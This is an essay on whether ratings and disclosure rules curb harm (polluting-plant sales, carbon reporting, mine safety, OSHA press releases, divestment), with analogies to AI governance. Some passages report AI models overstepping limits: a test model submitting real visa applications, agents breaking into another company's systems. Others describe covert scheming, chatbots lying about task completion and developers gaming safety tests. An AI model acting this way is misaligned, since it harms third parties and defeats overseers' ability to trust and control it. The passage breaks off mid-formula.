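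The sellers' ratings rose anyway. Compared with companies that sold no polluting plant, their environmental scores from the rater KLD improved by 27% of a standard deviation, and their overall ESG scores by 22%. The results were similar with ratings from Refinitiv and MSCI, so raters that often disagree seem to have agreed that selling a polluting plant was an improvement. The sellers' chance of facing an EPA enforcement action also fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, against an average of 7.4%. Companies that sold other kinds of assets received neither benefit.

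Suppose a company's five plants release a combined 1,000 tonnes of pollution a year, and it sells the one that releases 600. The company's own pollution falls by 60%, but if the buyer runs the plant as before, the five plants still release 1,000 tonnes. A rater that gives the company a better score has measured the company correctly, even though people downwind of the plant are exposed to as much pollution as before.

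The buyers faced less pressure to reduce pollution. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be private companies, 5.1 points less likely to have an ESG rating and 4.8 points less likely to have had a recent environmental scandal. These differences are modest, so many plants must have gone to companies much like the seller. But buyers often were, or later became, the seller's suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, which would let the seller keep using what the plant produced. Duchin and colleagues describe such sales as a cosmetic redrawing of the company's boundaries.

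Greenwashing is a plausible explanation for these results, but a company may have several reasons for selling a plant, and the researchers cannot observe its motives. The timing suggests that public pressure played a part. After an environmental scandal, a company was nearly twice as likely to sell a polluting plant, but its sales of other assets showed no such increase. In the long run, pressure to sell could lower the price of dirty plants and discourage companies from building them. Duchin and colleagues found no sign of this, but they accept that it might appear only after the period their data cover.

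Investors rewarded the sales. The seller's shares returned 3 to 4 percentage points more around the announcement when the plant was among the most polluting quarter of plants than when it was among the least polluting quarter. Information, ratings and share prices all changed, and the company made a real change to its business, but the harm continued under another owner.

### Four ways to improve a score

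Companies can game a rating by changing the paperwork, changing what the rating covers, choosing who rates them, or optimizing for the test. Each tactic has a plausible counterpart in AI, though the AI examples here are hypothetical.

Paperwork is the easiest thing for a company to change. After selling a polluting plant, companies were about 12 percentage points more likely to tell investors about improvements in their environmental performance. Some claims are false. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites one study that found US public companies widely misstated their carbon emissions, and another that found investors hardly reacted when companies missed their carbon targets. A frontier AI developer could rewrite its safety framework to promise "rigorous evaluation" and keep running the same tests. A rater that scores written policies would probably give the developer a better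 grade.

The plant sales show how a company can instead change what its disclosures and ratings cover. A developer might move a dangerous training run into a joint venture, or have raters assess only the models it sells and not a more capable one that its own staff use. This is harder to catch than a false claim, because everything the developer reports about itself may be true. It overlaps with leakage, a familiar problem for carbon rules in which emissions move to places the rules don't cover.

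A company can choose a lenient rater whenever several raters compete and it can pick among them. A developer could invite three outside groups to test a model before release, then invite back only the one with the mildest report. After a few rounds it might not need to drop anyone, because testers who depend on the developer for access or income would know, much as the credit raters did, that a harsh report could get them dropped.

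Training to the test means designing a product to pass a known measurement. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which let issuers reach their target grades with less protection for investors. Moody's rewarded diversity across sectors, and CDO managers responded by buying other kinds of asset-backed securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz infer that a rating model can influence which securities issuers create. Factories may also be able to behave better while investors are watching. *Seeing Is Not Believing* uses satellite data to study air pollution at Chinese plants around the dates of investors' visits.

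An AI developer could train a model to refuse every question in a published test on biological weapons without stopping it from answering the same questions when they are worded differently. The model would get a perfect score, and ordinary use might not reveal the weakness for years, because very few users ever ask for such help.

### What reforms can fix

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, did little to change the practice of issuers paying for their own ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011). A Senate panel suggested that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, should rank raters by accuracy. That could work for corporate bonds, which default fairly often, but would be much less useful for rare, correlated losses. A ranking published in 2006 would have been based on calm years, so the most lenient agency might have looked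 as accurate as any other.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) provides better evidence that incentives affect ratings. It compared two departments of the same agency that had different financial incentives, one that rated new CDOs and one that monitored them afterwards. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions, and neither changes in the asset pool nor the time between the two reports explained the gap. Differences in reputation or general competence are also unlikely to explain it, since both departments belonged to one agency. The CDOs that received the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later.

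This strengthens the case for having investors pay, but it does not directly test investor-paid ratings. Investors have conflicts of their own. A fund that can hold only highly rated bonds does not want a rater to downgrade the ones it owns, and before 2008 such funds liked AAA bonds that paid unusually high interest. ESG raters sell mainly to investors, yet they still raised the scores of companies that sold polluting plants. Taking the choice of rater away from the company should make shopping and catering harder, but it would not stop a company from rewriting its policies, moving activities outside the company or preparing for a known test.

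Duchin and colleagues recommend that regulators and raters also count pollution from a company's suppliers and partners. A company could then no longer improve its score by selling a plant to a supplier and buying back the output, though it could still do so by selling to an unrelated buyer. Another approach is to require each plant to report, no matter who owns it, as the EPA does. The researchers used those reports to discover that pollution had not fallen. A comparable rule for AI would attach the duty to report to the model or the training run, so that the duty remained when a developer handed the work to somebody else.

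## Mandatory carbon reporting: how far emissions fell

The EPA collects carbon figures from American plants much as it collects figures on their toxic releases. Since 2010 its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required most facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions, and the agency publishes the figures for each plant. In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to state their total emissions in their annual reports. Neither rule requires anyone to emit less, but the main studies estimate that the rules led to cuts of between 7% and 16%. Other policies may explain part of these cuts, and some emissions may have moved to plants that do not report.

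### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Emissions may fall after a rule because of a recession or cheap natural gas, and difference-in-differences tries to subtract such causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that covered factories emitted an average of 100 tonnes before a reporting rule and 85 tonnes after it. Over the same period, uncovered factories went from 90 tonnes to 82. The estimated effect is

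(85 − 100) − (82 − 90) = −15 + 8 = −7

The covered factories cut 15 tonnes, but 8 of those would probably have gone anyway, so the method credits the rule with 7.

The method assumes that without the rule the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers usually check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but not proven. If the government had also taxed the covered factories' coal in the year the rule began, the 7 tonnes would include the effect of the tax. One of the British estimates has this kind of problem.

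### Britain: 8% or 15%?

In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared 24 British listed companies with 104 listed companies in other western European countries from 2009 to 2018. They took their data from the register of the EU's carbon market, where outside verifiers check each industrial site's figures. Both groups reported to this register before and after the British rule, so a change in bookkeeping cannot explain the result.

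The British companies' direct emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of other European companies. Their emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales and 13% relative to production costs, so they had not simply produced less. But the gap closed after about two years. The other companies may have cut their emissions too, or the British companies' emissions may have risen again.

The estimate depends heavily on which sites the researchers count, because it covers only 24 British companies. They left out sites that had closed or nearly stopped running. If they had treated every closure as a response to the rule, the estimated cut would have been about 25%, but companies rarely close a steelworks because they have to report emissions in their annual report. An earlier draft under the same title (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2020) put the cut at 14% to 18%, roughly double the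 published figure.

*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same rule, and its latest version estimated that emissions fell by about 16%. An early version compared 163 British companies with 356 elsewhere in Europe and estimated a fall of 14.8%. In that version, direct emissions fell by 7.7%, almost exactly what Downar and colleagues found, and emissions from purchased energy fell by 18.9%.

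The larger total therefore comes mostly from purchased energy, where the evidence is less convincing. In 2013 Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for electricity producers. As British electricity became cleaner, any company that bought it could report lower emissions without changing anything itself. Downar and colleagues' 8% is the safer estimate because they studied only direct emissions, partly to avoid this problem, and excluded power producers.

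### The American program

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American industrial facilities with Canadian ones from 2010 to 2013. Large Canadian facilities had been publishing their emissions since 2004, so the American reporting program changed nothing for them. The study excluded power plants, which already had detailed reporting requirements, and facilities in California, which had its own strict environmental rules. After the EPA published the first figures in January 2012, American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Most of the American facilities had never published their emissions before, whereas in Britain anyone could already have added up the emissions of a company's sites from the EU register.

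It is harder to say whether the facilities became cleaner or just produced less, because few of them publish their output. Tomar used other pollutants as a stand-in for output. A paper mill, for example, gives off a fairly fixed amount of chemical vapour for each tonne of pulp, so the ratio of its carbon emissions to its vapour indicates how much carbon it emits per tonne. By this measure, emissions per unit of output fell by about 7%, which suggests that most of the cut came from cleaner production. However, the result was no longer statistically significant with a full set of controls.

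Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied the power plants that Tomar left out. They followed 2,055 plants from 2004 to 2018, comparing those in the program with exempt plants, most of them too small to have to report. The government had already published emissions data for both groups, but in a form that was much harder to use. The covered plants' carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour fell by 7% relative to the exempt plants'. A plant that lowered this rate could still have emitted more in total if it generated more electricity.

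Covered plants that burned coal or oil were more likely than exempt ones to switch fuel. Natural gas became cheap during these years, and a large plant may gain more from switching than a small one, so gas prices could explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues reply that the 25,000-tonne threshold is arbitrary, so cheap gas alone should not make a coal plant just above it more likely to switch than one just below. This argument would be strong if they had compared only plants near the threshold, but their main estimate uses plants of all sizes.

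The table gives the four estimates with approximate 95% ranges, which follow from the test statistics in each paper.

| Study | Covered group and comparison group | Measure | Estimated change | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | British and other European companies | Direct emissions | −8% | −2% to −12% |
| Jouvenot and Krueger, early version | British and other European companies | Total emissions | −15% | −8% to −21% |
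| Tomar | American and Canadian industrial facilities | Total emissions | −8% | −2% to −14% |
| Yang and colleagues | Covered and exempt American power plants | Emissions per megawatt-hour | −7% | −4% to −10% |

All four ranges exclude zero, but two include cuts as small as 2%. The ranges account only for chance, not for errors such as a badly chosen comparison group.

Some reporting rules seem to have achieved little. Matisoff (2013), whom Yang and colleagues cite, found that state-level reporting rules had no effect on the emissions performance of American power plants. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (2024), a study of France's rule for organisations with more than 500 employees, stresses how little evidence there is on which designs work, especially for private companies.

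The evidence from China is more favourable. *Navigating Emission Reduction* reports that companies' emissions fell after a disclosure rule, both in total and relative to company size, compared with similar companies outside the rule. This evidence is weaker than verified figures would be, because the data provider estimated emissions for companies that did not publish them.

Voluntary reporting has a worse record. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Whether voluntary GHG disclosure could help improve subsequent GHG performance*, found no link between disclosure and performance in developing economies. In developed ones, companies often disclosed more while their performance worsened.

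### Emissions that moved

Yang and colleagues found that when a company owned both power plants that had to report their emissions and plants that were exempt, emission rates fell at the reporting plants and rose by 25% to 56% at the exempt ones. In the later journal version of the paper, they report that the reduction disappears when measured across whole companies. This leakage within companies suggests that owners cared enough about the publicity to try to avoid it.

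The increase at exempt plants may still have involved few tonnes. Suppose a company has a covered plant that emits 1 million tonnes a year and an exempt one that emits 15,000. If both generate as much electricity as before, a 7% lower emission rate at the large plant saves 70,000 tonnes, while a 50% higher rate at the small one adds only 7,500. The small plant could not add much more and stay exempt, because it would have to report at 25,000 tonnes.

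The company-level result is also fragile. In the 2021 version, 93% of the company-level observations came from companies with at least one covered plant, so there were very few others to compare them with. The evidence that owners treated covered and uncovered plants differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that their total emissions did not fall.

The cuts do not appear to have come from companies moving production abroad. Tomar found that they were concentrated in industries that cannot easily move, such as cement, which is costly to ship relative to its price.

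The British evidence does less to rule out leakage. Downar and colleagues excluded sites that changed owners, so the 8% reduction did not come from companies selling dirty plants, as happened in the American plant-sale study. But the researchers could not observe sites outside Europe. A company can also lower its direct emissions by shutting its own generator and buying electricity, or by paying a supplier to do the dirtiest step of its production.

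Most of a typical company's carbon footprint comes from its suppliers and customers. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that these emissions average 11.4 times the combined emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy. For a company with that ratio, an 8% cut in emissions from operations and purchased energy lowers the whole footprint by about 0.6%. The British rule did not require companies to report supplier and customer emissions, and Jouvenot and Krueger found no reduction in them.

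### Why companies responded

Companies may have cut emissions because measuring them for the first time revealed cheap ways to do so. The American program makes this testable, because facilities measured their emissions for two years before the EPA published any figures. No carbon figures exist from before those two years, so Tomar estimated them from the facilities' reported emissions of carbon monoxide, which burning fuel also produces. Emissions did not fall significantly during the two years of private measurement. The 95% range runs from a 3% cut to an 11% rise, so measurement alone reduced emissions at most slightly. After publication, emissions in the same sample fell by about 11%.

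Comparison with rivals explains more of the cuts. When the EPA published the 2010 figures in early 2012, facilities could see whether they emitted more carbon per unit of output than their competitors. Those that compared badly in the 2010 figures made larger cuts during 2012. The 2011 figures, which were newer but not yet public, did not predict the cuts. If dirty facilities had just been catching up with better technology, the newer figures should have predicted the cuts at least as well.

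Tomar also used records of which companies looked up other firms' financial filings. Facilities whose owners often did so cut their emissions by about 7 percentage points more than the rest. Within industries, the spread between high and low emitters narrowed by 20% to 31%, depending on the measure. Jouvenot and Krueger found a similar narrowing in Britain, where the heaviest emitters made the largest cuts.

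The evidence on whether investors put pressure on companies is mixed. Tomar found no strong sign that they did so at American companies. Around the date the emissions data were published, shares in high-emitting companies did about as well as shares in low-emitting ones. Before the program began, the EPA received 766 letters about its proposed rules for fuel burning, the largest source of emissions, and none came from an investor. But Yang and colleagues found a larger improvement, about 10%, at power plants owned by publicly traded companies, which they take as a sign of shareholder pressure.

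In Britain, institutional investors responded by reducing their holdings in high emitters relative to low emitters, according to Jouvenot and Krueger. Share prices also fell when companies' first reports showed higher emissions than those of their industry peers, and rose when they showed lower ones. Managers may have cut emissions to avoid such selling and price falls, although the timing alone cannot prove it. Whether such selling raises a company's funding costs is a separate question.

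The form of the disclosure may explain the difference between the two countries. A British shareholder could find one emissions figure in the annual report, while the American data came plant by plant, often with inconsistent names for the owners. Tomar spent 50 to 100 hours working out what kind of company owned each facility. He accepted in a later blog post that the climate rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had proposed for listed companies might reduce emissions in ways other than those his study highlights.

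Fear of new laws also seems to have reduced emissions. The American program's main purpose was to gather data for future climate policy, and Tomar found that emissions fell by about 5% more at facilities in states whose senators had supported climate bills. Companies also began to prepare before they had published anything. Chen, Hsieh and Hsu (2025) found in *Grow in the Sun* that high emitters produced more low-carbon patents after the EPA proposed the program, and that their emissions fell. If companies cut emissions because they expect regulation, a reporting rule may work less well where regulation looks unlikely.

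### How much is 8%?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimated in 2023 that global emissions would have to fall 43% between 2019 and 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Facilities in the American program emit about half of the country's greenhouse gases, so a one-time cut of 8% at every facility would reduce national emissions by about 4%.

So far, carbon prices have not clearly cut emissions much more than disclosure has. In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Communications*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed 21 pricing schemes and found reductions of 5% to 21% where the effect was statistically significant, or 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Nobody has applied such a correction to the four disclosure estimates above, so the comparison makes disclosure look somewhat better than it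 should. However, the British companies in Downar's sample were already paying for their emissions through the EU carbon market, so their 8% reduction was in addition to any reduction caused by that price.

Most of the carbon prices in the meta-analysis were low, and a government that wants to cut emissions further can raise them. A reporting requirement is harder to strengthen once the emissions figures are public.

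Direct enforcement can force more expensive changes. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng, 2024) examines what American power plants did after the EPA found them in violation of environmental rules. The plants generated less electricity, burned less coal, and installed more efficient generators and scrubbers (equipment that cleans exhaust gases). Their owners' capital spending and debts rose, and so did electricity prices. Such spending is good evidence that a rule has changed companies' decisions. By contrast, Downar and colleagues found no significant rise in production costs or capital spending after the British reporting rule took effect. The companies may have found inexpensive ways to cut emissions, which would limit how far the cuts can go.

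The effects of these policies are becoming harder to separate as the policies accumulate. Many large companies now have voluntary climate targets and also face carbon prices, subsidies and regulations that vary by place. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues stress in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (2026) that voluntary cuts are hard to tell from those that policy would have caused anyway.

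### Climate reporting law in late 2026

The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, the source of the best American evidence, may soon end. In September 2025 the agency proposed to withdraw most of the program's reporting requirements. Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues still described the change as a proposal in July 2026, in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*. They warned that it would end or severely delay data collection from more than 8,000 facilities.

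The SEC adopted its climate rule in March 2024 but suspended it a month later, after opponents sued. In March 2025 the commission voted to stop defending the rule in court. The European Union has kept its sustainability reporting law but narrowed it. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which exempts most of the companies the original law would have covered.

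California has moved in the other direction with SB 253, which requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their direct emissions and those from purchased energy. The first reports are due from November 2026. *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) noted in August that the law would cover Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had published its emissions. The reports will give some indication of the developers' electricity use, but the law does not require them to report on catastrophic risk.

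### AI has no equivalent of a tonne

Carbon emissions are unusually easy to report. As Downar and colleagues point out, companies can measure them physically, convert different gases into a single unit and have an outsider check the result. Companies need figures like these to compare themselves with rivals. The manager of a cement works, for example, can see that a competitor emits less per tonne of cement and try to find out why. Frontier AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is. They could publish their computing power, their security incidents or their results on a test about biological weapons, but a developer that looked better than its rivals on all three might still be building the most dangerous model.

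Even with a good unit for measuring AI risk, a small percentage cut might achieve less than the same cut in carbon emissions. Each tonne of carbon that a company avoids emitting reduces warming a little, whatever other companies do, so an 8% cut is worth having. If developers carried out 8% fewer dangerous training runs, the chance of a catastrophe might hardly change, because one run could be enough to cause it.

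The carbon studies are more useful for designing a rule. In the American program, emissions fell after the reports were published, not while facilities reported privately to the EPA. This is a reason to doubt that confidential reports to a regulator would change developers' conduct by themselves. The response also seems to have depended partly on the prospect of legislation. If an AI rule exempted models below a certain size, the power-plant results suggest that developers would take less care with the exempt ones. The reporting threshold limits how much an exempt power plant can emit, but nobody knows how much harm a model just under an AI threshold could do.

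## Mine-safety records: a case where disclosure reduced harm

The carbon-reporting rules seem to have produced cuts that cost companies little. A rule for American mines is better evidence that disclosure can make companies give something up. Since 2010, mine owners that report to the SEC have had to list their safety violations in their financial reports. Serious injuries at their mines then fell by about 13% relative to other mines, and coal output per hour of work also fell. The rule revealed almost nothing new, because the government had already been publishing the same violations online for ten years.

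### A public record moves into the financial report

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia then added a provision on mines, Section 1503, to the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress was working on at the time. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate, had already been posting each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, but Rockefeller argued that companies did not have to disclose their safety records publicly.

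Section 1503, which was still in the U.S. Code in January 2026, makes companies list serious violations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger and orders miners out of part of a mine, the company must file a separate notice within four business days. The rule has no materiality threshold, so Berkshire Hathaway, a huge conglomerate that owns several mines, has to report their violations even though few of its investors would base a decision on them.

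Hans Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, measured the rule's effect with difference-in-differences, comparing 2,726 mines whose owners report to the SEC with 23,533 mines whose owners do not, from 2002 to 2013. (A different Christensen studied disagreement between ESG raters.) After the rule, inspectors found about 11% fewer violations per hour of inspection at the covered mines, relative to the other mines. The 13% fall in injuries covers only those that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence, and works out at roughly one fewer such injury a year for every 500 full-time miners.

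Minor violations, which companies need not report, decreased along with serious ones. They should have increased if inspectors had become more lenient and relabelled serious violations as minor, knowing that serious ones would now appear in financial reports. Serious injuries are also hard to hide, and a mine that fails to report one risks severe penalties.

As safety improved, covered coal mines produced 7.1% less coal per hour worked, relative to the others. Christensen and colleagues assume that labour costs equal about an eighth of a coal mine's revenue, so the loss comes to about 0.9% of revenue. The mine owners appear to have accepted lower output in exchange for safety, and a meaningful constraint requires that kind of sacrifice.

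Public anger after Upper Big Branch could have produced the same result if it fell harder on well-known listed companies than on private ones. In 2006, however, when another mine disaster led to a safety law that applied to every mine, the two groups responded alike. One earlier episode can't settle the matter, but it makes anger a less likely explanation. Listed companies also didn't start selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often, as companies under pressure did with polluting plants. And because the disclosure rule covers every mine a company operates, an owner could not move work to an exempt mine of its own, as some power companies seem to have done with their emissions.

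### Why repeating a known fact can matter

MSHA usually posts inspection results within 24 hours, sooner than any financial report, so investors could already have looked them up, but few people did. In 2015 the agency's website ranked about 54,500th among American sites. Its entries often named a subsidiary or joint venture instead of the parent company, and nobody published a full list of the mines each company owned. Section 1503 made each company compile its own record, which an investor would otherwise have had to piece together mine by mine, much as Tomar had to with the EPA's emissions data.

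A financial report also reaches people who aren't looking for safety data, such as analysts and reporters. Senior executives have to certify the report, so they have the violations in front of them every quarter. A fund manager who owns the shares can no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of the violations.

Investors reacted to the notices. Before the rule, share prices did not move detectably when an imminent danger order appeared only on MSHA's website. Once companies also had to file a notice, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% over the five trading days after the order. Shares fell by about 2% after a company's first notice and by about 0.55% after later ones, as one would expect if the first notice alerted investors to a problem they had overlooked. The statistical evidence is not strong, because several of these results are significant only at the 10% level and 114 of the 151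 companies never filed a notice.

Mutual funds cut their holdings by 0.7% in quarters when an order appeared on the website, compared with other quarters, and by 1.6% when the company also filed a notice. Funds that describe themselves as socially responsible sold considerably more, but they owned only about 0.3% of the average company. As with MSCI's downgrades, the funds' sales seem too small to explain the fall in prices.

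*How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, a case study of one mining company, found no significant share-price reaction to the company's routine safety disclosures. This is consistent with the larger study if investors notice an urgent warning about one mine but skip a table of violations at the back of a quarterly report. Olsen et al. (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, conclude that compulsory disclosures are unlikely to achieve their goals unless research first establishes the best threshold for reporting. The fall in injuries is evidence against this conclusion, since the mine rule has no threshold.

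It is less clear that investors caused the fall in injuries. Managers may have acted out of embarrassment, and Christensen and colleagues say they cannot judge how important that was. Glaeser and Guay (2017), in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, question how far the result extends to other disclosures in SEC filings. It might not extend to frontier AI developers, because their accidents often make the news, whereas MSHA's website was obscure. Repeating those accidents in a financial report might add little.

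### One press release, 210 inspections

Publicity has also improved safety without investors. In May 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most other kinds of American workplace, adopted a common policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate a fine down to just below it.

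*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment, in what economists call a regression discontinuity design. A factory fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the first. If safety then improves more around the first factory than around the second, publicity is the likely cause.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that after a press release about one workplace, others in the same sector within 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations. The effect weakened with distance, to about 30% within 50 kilometres, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). An inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%, which is less than the reduction within 5 kilometres after a press release.

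Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, because a press release reaches many workplaces at once. In a 2022 presentation, Johnson put the average improvement within 50 kilometres at 75% of what OSHA would achieve by inspecting every workplace there. At that rate, a press release that reached 280 workplaces would have the same effect as 210 inspections. The ratio depends a good deal on the method, and a 2017 draft by Johnson gave a deliberately cautious figure of at least 40. Even 40 would be a lot for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of workplaces a year. The draft also found fewer serious accidents nearby, so the gains went beyond paperwork.

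The improvement was measurable only where labour unions were strong. If employers had simply feared an inspection, they should also have responded where unions were weak. Johnson infers that workers used the publicity to demand safer conditions, and that unions gave them the power to insist.

### What made disclosure work

In both cases the harm happened often enough to be counted. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) lists almost 100,000 injuries that caused miners to lose working days at American mines between 2000 and 2012. Government inspectors recorded the violations, so a company could not improve its record just by describing itself more favourably. The company named in the record was plainly responsible, and many remedies were cheap. At a Georgia poultry plant that OSHA publicised in 2009, for example, the faults included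 missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring.

Carbon reporting met much the same conditions, and emissions fell. The union result suggests another condition, that someone must be able to make a bad record hurt the company. But disclosure had some effect in all these cases, so we cannot tell from them which conditions are essential. We would need to compare them with similar rules that failed.

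### Which conditions hold for AI

The responsible developer is usually easy to identify, at least while it runs the model itself. Measuring its safety record is harder because there are no catastrophes to count. A disclosure rule would have to rely on precursors, and the best candidates are near misses and security incidents.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report that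 Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*.

Incident counts need to be adjusted for the amount of activity before they are a usable measure. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that a British-funded observatory logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. The observatory relies on posts on X, so its count could double because more people are using AI agents or because such stories have become popular. Christensen and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing violations by hours of inspection and injuries by hours worked. An AI count could be divided in a similar way, perhaps by the number of tasks that agents attempted. It would also have to account for how hard each developer looks for incidents. Otherwise, a company that searches its logs carefully would appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

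Inspection is the condition that AI most clearly fails to meet. MSHA must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year. For AI, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that existing rules do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A break-in has an outside victim who can confirm that it happened, so security incidents are a closer match for mine violations than near misses inside a developer's own tests, which may have no outside witness.

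Some remedies are as cheap as a guardrail. For example, cutting the test model off from live websites would have prevented the visa applications. But there is no cheap way to ensure that a capable model isn't covertly pursuing a goal its developer never gave it. Parekh notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July, a step that must cost far more than fixing a test environment.

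### Do small accidents predict disasters?

Even a perfect count of small incidents would help only if reducing them also made a catastrophe less likely. The idea that it would dates back in industrial safety to at least the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich, after analysing about 50,000 incidents, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. If they all have the same causes, a company that deals with the near misses will also prevent the major injury.

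Similar arguments now appear in work on AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes near misses as frequent early warnings of failures that eventually do serious damage, and recommends that auditors check whether developers look for them. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched public posts for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Most of the deception they found was low-stakes, according to Common Dreams, but they see it as a precursor to behaviour that could lead to a loss of control.

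Mine-safety records give the argument only weak support. Yorio and Moore found that each permanently disabling injury at a mine multiplied the odds of a fatal accident the next year by 6.6. But large mines have more accidents of every kind, and adjusting for hours worked and other incidents reduced the figure to 1.37. After the adjustment, each near miss raised the odds by only 2%, and ordinary injuries no longer predicted fatal accidents. In *Lagging or leading?*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) studied a later period and estimated that each near miss raised the odds by 3%, so ten more near misses would raise them by about a third.

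Neither study provides much evidence about disasters. Only one miner died in 392 of the later study's 413 fatal cases, and Upper Big Branch, where 29 died, counts as a single case. The same study found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal accident. The mines may have become more dangerous or more careful about reporting.

BP's experience is a more direct objection. In March 2005, its Texas City refinery suffered one of the most serious workplace disasters in the United States. BP had been reducing personal injuries, such as those from falls, and took this as a sign that its refineries were under control. CBS News reported that the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) called that a mistake. Preventing falls does little to keep flammable material inside the pipes. The Department of Energy (2007) concluded that the injury figures had given the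 company a false sense of confidence.

The panel nevertheless believed that such explosions are preventable, so BP's mistake was to rely on the wrong precursor. A refinery can count leaks and failed alarms, which are part of how an explosion begins. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be any time a model got past a control meant to contain it, whether or not it did damage. A count of chatbots that lied about finishing a task would be closer to the injury rate BP relied on.

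Choosing the right incidents takes analysis, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. More capable AI models may also be better at concealing what they do, whereas a more dangerous gas leak at a refinery is no harder to detect. If reported AI incidents fell, a regulator could not tell from the count alone whether controls had improved or models had become harder to catch.

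## Fossil-fuel divestment: whether investors can make a business costlier to fund

When investors sold shares in high-emitting British companies and in mine owners with safety violations, the share prices fell. A lower share price matters to a company mainly when it needs to raise money. Campaigners for fossil-fuel divestment try to lower share prices by persuading universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. One prominent estimate is that boycotts raise polluting companies' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Other estimates are much larger, but there is also evidence that costlier funding makes polluting companies dirtier.

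### How a boycott could raise the cost of capital

An oil company loses no money when a university sells its shares, because somebody else buys them. Berk and van Binsbergen explain in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025) that the sale can affect the company in only two ways. The new owners may use their votes differently, but they probably care less about the climate than the university did. Or the sale may lower the share price, which raises the company's cost of capital.

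Suppose investors expect an oil company to earn $8 a year per share indefinitely. At a price of $100, a buyer expects a return of 8%. If a boycott pushes the price down to $95, a buyer expects about 8.4%. The company now has to give up more of its future profit for every dollar it raises, so it should turn down a new oil field earning 8.2% that it would have developed before the boycott.

The price falls because the remaining investors already hold as many oil shares as they want. Buying more would expose them further to a drop in the oil price, and they want a higher expected return for taking that risk. But if oil shares mostly rise and fall with the rest of the market, these investors can sell some other shares and end up with nearly the same risk as before, so they will want very little extra return.

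### A formula for the effect

Berk and van Binsbergen's model has one group of investors who refuse to hold "dirty" shares, while everyone else buys whatever offers the best balance of risk and return. The boycott widens the gap in cost of capital between dirty and clean companies by approximately

ΔR − ΔR* ≈ MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

Here ΔR is the gap with the boycott and ΔR* is the gap without it. The other terms are:

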